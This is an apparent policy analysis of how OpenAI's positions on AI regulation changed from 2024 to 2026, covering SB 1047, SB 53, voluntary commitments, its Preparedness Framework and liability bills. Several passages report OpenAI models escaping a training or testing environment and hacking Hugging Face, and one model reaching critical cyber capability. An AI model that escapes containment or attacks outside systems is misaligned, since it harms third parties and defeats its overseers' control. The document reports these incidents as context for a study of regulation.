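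In August 2024, OpenAI could have been a company that supported regulation but objected to SB 1047, or one that would oppose any bill. Altman had asked for a strong federal institution fifteen months earlier, but OpenAI had not endorsed a bill to create one. Over the following year, it looked more like a company that would oppose any bill. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for a licensing agency. OpenAI also opposed SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

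The company's position changed again in 2026. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

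OpenAI went further that month by endorsing a measure that would require outside reviews of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The measure would bind OpenAI itself, which the three federal bills in Kwon's letter would not have done. So by the autumn of 2026 it was no longer accurate to say that OpenAI praised regulation but rejected every actual proposal. The change is weak evidence of what the company wanted in 2024, however, because a serious accident with its own models happened in between.

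### The proposal of November 30, 2026

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

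Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal rests on two principles. Limits on AI could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress. It wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. Perplexity does not measure that directly, so someone would have to work out at what score monitoring starts to fail.

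Like Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate, this one would make a company prove something about safety before it passes a capability threshold. But in 2023 he wanted an agency that could take a licence away, whereas the November proposal is for an agreement among labs. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). That description is too harsh on the principles, because a rule that requires proof of safeguards could stop a lab that had none. But it is a reasonable description of the proposal until someone sets the limit and decides who will check compliance, because no lab could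 yet be shown to have broken the rules.

Judged on the proposal alone, OpenAI most resembles the company that praises regulation in general. The proposal looks better beside OpenAI's requests in September, when it asked Congress to make testing and outside assessment compulsory. On September 21, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called for national and international standards and common rules for reporting incidents. If the November thresholds are meant to fit into such a system, OpenAI is closer to the company that wants strict national rules.

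OpenAI's conduct also provides some evidence. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. Altman said that month that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). A pause that costs money is better evidence than a statement, though this one followed an accident and OpenAI could end it at any time.

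OpenAI could make its intentions clearer by publishing a figure for the first threshold before any of its models comes close to it, and by naming an outside body to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A bill that wrote the thresholds into law and gave a regulator the power to halt training would be a harder test, because OpenAI would have to endorse the text, say which changes would win its support, or oppose it. If OpenAI praised the bill's aims but opposed the bill without naming a version it would accept, it would be doing what Kwon did with SB 1047 in August 2024.

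## Voluntary promises and legal duties

Altman had proposed a government licensing agency, and OpenAI had also made promises about its own conduct. The claim in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that the company had "already largely agreed to" SB 1047's requirements depends on these promises. If the claim is right, OpenAI was opposing little more than the legal enforcement of commitments it had already made.

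### What OpenAI had promised by August 2024

OpenAI and six other companies made eight commitments to President Biden's administration in July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make a model do something dangerous. The tests would cover risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with governments and one another.

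Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, those clauses did not cover a new model that only matched a rival's best, whereas SB 1047 would have covered any model above its computing and cost thresholds. Fortune (2023) reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

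The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In the same document, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". This helps the former employees' case, because OpenAI had signed a text that described the commitments as a step toward law. The text did not specify whether that law had to be federal.

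In May 2024, OpenAI and 15 other organisations made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They said their approach "may evolve in the future", and promised to explain any changes publicly.

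OpenAI already had such a framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. The company would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. A model that could help anyone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, for example, would rate high. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any that still rated critical.

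### The promises beside the bill

| Duty under SB 1047 | OpenAI's promises by August 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety plan | Seoul commitments; OpenAI had published its framework in 2023 | Already promised |
| Test for severe harm before release | White House and Seoul commitments; the framework | Already promised |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Seoul commitments and the framework, using thresholds OpenAI set | Already promised |
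| Protect models from theft and misuse | White House and Seoul commitments; the framework | Already promised |
| Keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests | Published reports on safety tests | Partly promised |
| Hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report | The framework: outside audits of test results, on OpenAI's schedule | Partly promised |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | General promises to share information | Partly promised |
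| Take reasonable care that a model's actions can be traced to it | White House commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images | Partly promised |
| Be able to shut down training and all copies the developer controls | The framework: stop development at critical risk | Mostly new |
| Send the state a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | None | New |
| Let employees take safety concerns to the state without reprisal | None | New |
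| Face state lawsuits, fines and damages | None | New |

OpenAI had promised most of what the bill would have required it to do to its models, but very little of what the bill would have let other people do to the company. Dividing the bill differently would change the count but not this pattern.

Outside audits are a less clear case. OpenAI had written in its framework that qualified, independent third parties would audit its risk ratings and safeguards. But its own safety advisers or leaders would decide when the audits took place, and it did not promise to publish the findings. The auditors would check test results, whereas an auditor under SB 1047 would have checked compliance with the law. Saunders and Kokotajlo did not cite the framework in this part of their letter. The White House and Seoul texts alone support a weaker claim about audits, since they contain little on the subject beyond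 a promise of outside testing.

The framework described pausing a model's development as a last resort. It did not mention the ability to shut down every copy in use, which the bill would have required before training began.

OpenAI's promises were stricter than the bill in one respect. SB 1047 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and most uses of it inside the company, but did not expressly prohibit further training. Both the Seoul commitments and the framework prohibited further training at the highest levels of risk.

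The letter's phrase "largely agreed to" is therefore fair for the bill's safety practices but not for its oversight. The former employees mostly acknowledged this when they called accountability the "main difference" between the bill and the promises. They should also have made an exception for whistleblower protection, because OpenAI could not have already agreed to it if, as they argued, employees still lacked it.

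### What changes when a promise becomes a duty

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI judged its own compliance. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leaders would review the evidence and make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, and could do so without consulting the group. The board of directors could reverse the decision, and from May 2024 it had a committee with the power to delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). All of these people answered to OpenAI or ran it. SB 1047 would have added outside oversight by an auditor, the Attorney General and ultimately a court. OpenAI would still have chosen and paid the auditor, but the auditor would have had to follow state rules. Auditors who deliberately misrepresented their findings would have faced fines.

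Under SB 1047, OpenAI would have kept much of its power to change its own safety commitments. It could already amend its framework by the same internal process it used for other safety decisions. The bill would also have let it rewrite its safety and security protocol, as long as it published the new version within 30 days of a material change. However, OpenAI could not have changed the bill's duty of reasonable care, yearly audit requirement or whistleblower rules.

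A company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks its reputation, although California law already forbids some misleading statements by businesses. A violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have led to fines, damages, punitive damages and payment of the state's legal costs. The bill would also have voided contract terms shifting this liability to customers.

### Why a company might pay to avoid a duty it expects to meet

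Suppose that a company has promised to hold back any model that fails its safety tests. It is 95 percent sure that it won't want to break the promise in the next five years, but there is a 5 percent chance that a rival will get ahead and that holding back a model will cost the company $2 billion. Releasing the model in that case would cost it $400 million through damage to its reputation, for a net saving of $1.6 billion. The freedom to break the promise is therefore worth 5 percent of $1.6 billion, or $80 million, today.

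A law that the company would always obey takes that freedom away. It also brings the cost of audits and paperwork, and some risk that the company will lose a lawsuit despite having done nothing wrong. All the figures are invented.

| Cost of being bound (invented figures) | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the freedom to release anyway | 5% × ($2,000 million − $400 million) | $80 million |
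| Losing a lawsuit wrongly | 2% × $500 million | $10 million |
| Audits and paperwork | Fixed | $5 million |
| Total | | $95 million |

This company would pay up to $95 million to avoid the law, even though it would almost certainly have kept its promise. A company that would never break the promise would still pay up to $15 million. Someone who knew only that both companies lobbied against the law could not tell them apart.

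The result also depends on how strong the law is. Suppose the only penalty were a fine of $100 million, or 10 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. In the bad case, the company would release the model anyway and pay the fine, so the law would reduce the value of its freedom by only $5 million. The total cost of the law would fall to $20 million, most of it from legal risk and paperwork. SB 1047's fines were calculated this way, but damages and court orders might have cost the company far more, so it is hard to say how much freedom the bill would have taken from OpenAI.

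### The innocent and the suspicious reading

A charitable interpretation is that OpenAI meant to keep its promises but feared being sued under the bill. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" have no fixed meaning for a technology this new, and a court would have applied them after an accident, when the danger looked obvious. A company that wrote an ambitious protocol and fell slightly short of it could have given the state evidence against it, so the law might have encouraged cautious companies to promise less. The bill partly guarded against this by having courts also consider the protocol's quality.

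On the suspicious reading, OpenAI wanted to keep the freedom shown in the first row of the table. This reading requires only that OpenAI thought it might someday want to break a promise, probably because of competition, even if it had no plan to do so. The public would most need the promise to hold at that time.

Kwon did not make the argument about vague standards in OpenAI's opposition letter. The innocent reading is therefore partly a defence that others can offer for OpenAI, though companies often leave their legal worries out of public letters. His silence does not support the suspicious reading either, because a company that wanted room to break its promises would be unlikely to say so. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence than the letter for judging both readings.

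### How well OpenAI kept the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the eight commitments. They searched for evidence published by the companies themselves by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

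OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, the average was about 53 percent, and Apple, which had signed the commitments a year after OpenAI, came last with 13.3 percent. OpenAI met every indicator on red-teaming and on publishing its safety evaluations, the commitments closest to SB 1047's testing duty. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks listed in the commitments. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, because each had agreed to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute examine its models. OpenAI announced its agreement on August 29, 2024, the day the Senate held its final vote on SB 1047.

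OpenAI missed the indicators for detecting insider threats, reporting its models' limitations, reporting their appropriate uses, empowering its trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand AI. Only the insider-threat indicator has much to do with SB 1047, which would have required protection against unauthorized access.

These scores are evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI made its promises only for show. But Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and a company could earn a point for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against the commitment. OpenAI wrote in its February 2025 update that it had invested significantly in safeguards against insider threats, but nobody outside the company could check whether this was true. Wang and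 colleagues considered this a flaw in the commitments, because the White House had created no way to monitor them.

The study also gives the innocent reading some support. The two scorers used the same criteria but initially agreed on only 75.6 percent of their judgments, partly because the commitments were so vague. A company therefore has some reason to worry about how a court would read a similar text. SB 1047 was more precise than the commitments, but it left the courts to interpret its central standard.

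### How OpenAI changed its framework

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, three months after the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information.

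OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside checks. In 2023 it had written that independent third parties "will" audit its ratings. In 2025 it said it would work with third parties "when available and feasible" if it thought a release warranted deeper testing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI no longer had to test fine-tuned versions of its models. He accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was happy overall that it had updated the framework, Fortune (2025) reported. The two texts mostly support his objection. In the earlier one, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, while in the later one it mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it was going to release a model's weights.

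OpenAI also added a clause that would let it lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, a situation much like the bad case in the example. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are real limits, and a company that wanted to break its promises quietly would not have published them. Still, the clause shows that OpenAI wanted room to respond to competition, and on the suspicious reading, a legal duty would have threatened that room.

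Other changes made the framework stricter or clearer. OpenAI began to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, when it used highly capable models on a large scale inside the company. It also let employees ask for summaries of test results. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to internal use, but considered the framework not much of a commitment because it generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

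SB 1047 would have allowed many of these changes. The bill did not name persuasion as a critical harm, and OpenAI published the new version with a list of what it had altered, which was consistent with both the bill and the Seoul commitments. But the bill would have required an audit every year from 2026, whether or not OpenAI thought one was warranted. OpenAI would also still have been legally required to assess models for nuclear and radiological weapons risks before release.

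OpenAI had written in its framework that it would halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put the largest planned run on hold. Much of the work on Astra stopped, but some continued under stricter security. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

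That response was burdensome, and OpenAI described it in detail. Whether it amounted to the promised halt depends on whether "may" was enough to trigger the rule and whether the new controls met the standard for critical models, and OpenAI decided both questions. It also announced that it would revise the framework, a change that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked to Astra's approach to the threshold. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable, so the revision was foreseen, though it looks like a rule change made to suit Astra. By September 1 the company was preparing a broad release of Astra, with its strongest cyber tools available only to a limited group of testers, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.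 The 2025 framework had listed restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard.

By then OpenAI also had legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it met requirements such as California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The risks it covers include "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework a year earlier. A company is less free to drop a risk from a plan written to satisfy someone else's rules than from its own voluntary plan.

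### The Illinois liability bill

OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill, SB 3444, gives a better idea of which legal duties it was trying to avoid. The bill would limit when people could sue AI developers over catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). It covers the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, the same figure as in SB 1047. The bill would protect developers only if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

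Under SB 1047, California could have sought damages from a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. The Illinois bill would protect the same developer if it had published its reports and had not been reckless. A developer is careless if it fails to take precautions that a reasonable company would have taken. To be reckless, it generally has to know of a serious risk and ignore it.

OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported approaches like this because they focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, warned against a patchwork of state rules and called for a federal framework, as Kwon had in 2024. The bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law, but it was still a state bill about catastrophic harm from frontier models, including harm from the weapons that Kwon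 had wanted to leave to federal agencies.

OpenAI was therefore willing to accept a state law that rewarded it for publishing safety reports, and it wanted that law to protect it from some of the lawsuits that might follow a disaster. This fits the innocent reading fairly well, since that reading is mainly about fear of liability. It also gives the public reason for concern, because a company that does not have to pay for the harm its carelessness causes has less reason to be careful, and publishing reports does not replace the lost incentive.

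The testimony came twenty months after Kwon's letter, where he did not mention liability, so it is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI objected to in 2024. By September 2026, when it asked Congress for mandatory rules, the company had accepted that several duties it once offered only as promises should be law. But none of those duties would require a developer to compensate the victims of an accident.

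## Federal rules instead of state rules

In his letter opposing SB 1047, Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should set such rules instead of California, not that the bill demanded too much of OpenAI. A company can sincerely hold that view and still want strict rules. If it does, it should support federal rules that do a similar job and treat later state bills the same way, and outsiders can check whether it has.

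### The case for leaving frontier models to Washington

In OpenAI's opposition letter, Kwon argued that the most serious risks from AI are matters of national security, that the experts on those risks work for federal agencies, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

The bill's list of critical harms supports the national security argument, since it began with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model could help someone build such a weapon, a tester may have to compare its answers with secret information, which the federal government has and California does not. Kwon added that the choice between open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules, which states do not write.

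Under SB 1047, developers, not the state, would have tested models for weapons risks. California would mainly have read reports and gone to court after an accident. An Attorney General can hire expert witnesses for such a case, as states do when they sue over chemicals or medicines. The bill would not have stopped a federal agency from testing the same model.

Kwon's worry about scarce experts was more convincing before Scott Wiener dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. Without it, California would have needed only a small board and some staff at an existing agency. One state hiring a few specialists would hardly have left the federal government short of them, though dozens of states doing so might have.

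The patchwork argument is harder to answer because a developer usually sells the same model across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Kwon compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. Later, in response to SB 53, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. The same reply applies to SB 1047 because it had a $100 million threshold.

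The state laws passed since then have created a patchwork of rules. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Complying would cost much more if one state required what another prohibited, or if dozens of states each wanted a separate audit.

### The objections from Congress

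Kwon relied on Zoe Lofgren for his warning that companies might leave. In her August 7 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she made a broader case against the bill. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI research, and her main objection was that the science of AI safety was too young to support legal duties. She argued that developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether their models might cause a critical harm, so companies would face liability under guidance that did not yet exist.

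Lofgren also thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, for which there was plenty of evidence. She feared that companies would stop publishing open models if the law held them responsible for how others used the models, and that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

Some of these objections still applied after the August amendments. Courts would still have had little settled practice for judging "reasonable care", and the original developer of an open model would still have had duties concerning its misuse. The objection about a kill switch was weaker, at least for open models, because the final bill only required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

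Most of Lofgren's case against SB 1047 would apply equally to a federal law. If nobody can yet measure a model's dangers reliably, Congress has no better basis for legislating than California does. Kwon quoted her on jobs and companies but did not adopt her doubts about catastrophic risk. Adopting them would have been awkward given Altman's own warnings. Lofgren also supported the bill's whistleblower protections, which William Saunders seems to have valued most.

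Eight members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill because of the obligations it would create, Fortune reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Their opposition gave political weight to Kwon's argument that Congress should act rather than California, though it did not mean that Congress was about to do so.

### Wiener's reply

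Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but said it had not and he doubted it would. He argued that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, leaving its residents' data unprotected. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) includes his reply. The privacy law is a good answer to Kwon's comparison with the internet, because it is a state law that internet companies obey. It also gives Kwon some support, since many other states later passed privacy laws with different terms.

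Wiener also said that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kwon named the safety and security protocols, enforcement by the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, and objected to state agencies having these responsibilities. But Wiener was right that Kwon did not criticise the content of the bill's safety duties. Kwon did not say that any duty was too strict, too vague or impossible to carry out, and he proposed no change to the wording.

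He overstated OpenAI's position when he added that the company had acknowledged that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported the bill's goal and "the intent behind some of its provisions".

The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* likewise did not insist on state regulation and accepted that Congress could override California's law. A month later, Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that a framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, with an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency, would be an important step. He therefore disagreed with OpenAI mainly about whether the rules would be binding, and much less about which government wrote them.

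### The federal measures OpenAI preferred

Kwon wrote that members of Congress had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", but the three OpenAI had endorsed did not regulate such models. The only measure he cited that put a duty on developers was President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

| Measure | Duty on frontier developers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI | Report large training runs and safety test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
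| Future of AI Innovation Act | None; voluntary standards | Lapsed; two senators revived it in February 2026 |
| CREATE AI Act | None; computing and data for researchers | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| NSF AI Education Act | None; scholarships and training | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |

The order directed the Commerce Department to require the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. So the federal efforts were partly mandatory, though a reader of the former employees' letter might assume they were entirely voluntary. But Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo were right that the order did not protect whistleblowers and could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

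Kwon did not clearly distinguish the executive order from the companies' promises. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the order, which included voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders; OpenAI had signed the White House commitments three months before Biden issued the order.

An executive order was also easier to undo than a law. Kwon wrote less than three months before a presidential election, and Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal the order. Trump repealed it in his first month back in office and replaced it with one about sustaining American dominance in AI (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

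The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the U.S. AI Safety Institute a firm basis in law. The heading of the bill's first part, as introduced, includes the word "voluntary" (U.S. Congress, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024). The version the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 also provided for voluntary guidelines, along with "rigorous testing", according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The last action Congress records on the bill is the committee's report of December 18, 2024. When Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell revived the bill in 2026, the standards were still voluntary, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

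### Whether companies left California

Lofgren had warned, in a passage that Kwon quoted, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Meta had just set a precedent for this by deciding to withhold an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. But OpenAI had talked of leaving Europe and then stayed, which supported the former employees' position.

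SB 53 offers a partial test of whether state regulation drives AI companies out of California. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that when Newsom signed the law, it covered five companies, all in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI did not leave. On August 28, 2026, eight months after the law took effect, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom from its San Francisco address, asking him to sign another AI bill, which suggests it was not trying to escape the state's regulation.

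This makes Kwon's prediction look exaggerated but does not refute it, because SB 53 is a much lighter law than SB 1047. Its maximum fine is $1 million, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before they passed it. Wiener said it focused on transparency rather than liability. A company that accepted SB 53 might still have moved some of its work to avoid damages claims and annual audits under SB 1047. Moving its headquarters would not have been enough, though, because both laws apply to companies based elsewhere that do business in California.

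By August 2025, OpenAI had narrowed its own warning. It said a liability regime might push startups out of California, but no longer warned of an exodus of the industry's engineers.

### The request for preemption in March 2025

Trump's revocation of the executive order removed the main federal measure that Kwon had cited. OpenAI had a chance to ask for a replacement two months later, when the White House invited proposals for an AI action plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for a partnership between government and industry on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participating companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of such rules.

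Under the proposal, federal agencies would test models on secure premises, share secret intelligence about threats and develop common technical standards, none of which a state could offer. Lehane counted 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year and argued that Chinese companies would gain from them, because states could enforce their laws more easily against American firms. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a Bloomberg Government commentary, treated preemption as a question of national security and economic power as well as federalism.

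But Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership, which is different from a national standard. A company could have joined it and escaped state laws on frontier safety without taking on any federal duty in return. He also wrote that people who build on or use OpenAI's tools should follow safety standards and be "held accountable when they don't", but he asked for AI companies themselves to be protected from liability.

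Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could not have granted the request on its own. The request still shows that by March 2025 OpenAI wanted relief from state regulation in exchange for voluntary cooperation, whereas in 2024 Kwon had argued for federal regulation instead of state regulation.

### What OpenAI did about SB 53

In July 2025, Wiener asked OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies for their views on SB 53, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*. The bill would make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect some whistleblowers.

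OpenAI set out its position in an August 11 letter to Newsom, which did not mention SB 53. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it was already committed to working with CAISI, so under this proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

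Lehane had a reasonable point about duplication, since the European code already contained duties similar to many that California was considering, and writing the same report twice does not improve safety. But a federal agreement alone would also have qualified a developer for the exemption, and OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was voluntary. California would have had no say in the agreement's terms and no way to enforce them. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode co-sponsored SB 53, said OpenAI had tried to "gut" the bill. The exemption as Lehane worded it would have done so for every developer that qualified.

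SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, includes a much narrower version of the idea. Newsom wrote in the *SB 53 Signing Message* (Office of the Governor of California) that the law authorised "a compliance pathway" for reporting critical incidents, and that the state should align its rules with any federal standards that matched or exceeded its protections. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", but added the condition "if implemented correctly".

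Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counted the company among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents". Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill. The California State Assembly's official analysis does not list OpenAI among the opponents. It lists two trade groups as opponents, three others as opposed unless the bill changed, and Anthropic as a supporter. In October 2025, Kwon wrote, "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards." Lehane claimed that the company had "worked to improve" the bill, a phrase that made Calvin laugh out loud, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

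The subject lines of OpenAI's letters to California officials help settle whether it opposed SB 53. The subject line of Kwon's 2024 letter ends with "OPPOSE", and that of the August 2026 letter about children's chatbots ends with "SUPPORT", but the 2025 letter's subject line has neither word. OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, so Kwon's denial is technically correct. But it did not support the bill before Newsom signed it, and it asked for an exemption that would have freed it from the law's requirements. People who say that OpenAI opposed SB 53 are describing what that request would have done. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that opponents such as Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group Chamber of Progress were making their case mostly in Wiener's office, so the public record may also be incomplete.

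Lehane wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but the company did so only after the bill became law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) gives the same order of events, even though its headline says that the company fought the law.

### Reverse federalism

Over the following year, OpenAI began to treat state laws as a route to a national standard. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, and OpenAI expressed support for it. By then Hochul had negotiated changes that removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI later backed SB 315 in Illinois, which goes beyond California's law by requiring independent audits. The company also supported SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill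 on liability.

OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism". On July 15, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could create a national standard in practice by passing laws that mirrored one another, which Congress could then build on. Calvin questioned the name, writing, "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me."

The idea addresses the patchwork argument, since companies can cope with several state laws if their requirements are similar. It was also a large change in OpenAI's position. Lehane listed three elements that states should share: a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. SB 1047 would have required a published safety protocol, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane did not list the bill's fines, damages or general duty of reasonable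 care, but his three elements are a large part of what Kwon had said a state should not impose.

Lehane kept some of the national security argument. He warned states against "mission creep" and said they should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. His version is easier to defend than Kwon's because it concerns who should test the models and allows states to require safety plans and audits. But it is a poor argument against SB 1047, because California would not have done the testing under that bill.

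On September 9, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The Legislature had already passed all four. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and audits for companion chatbots used by children. AB 1864 would make companies that produce synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards, to make it harder for someone to obtain a dangerous pathogen with AI's help.

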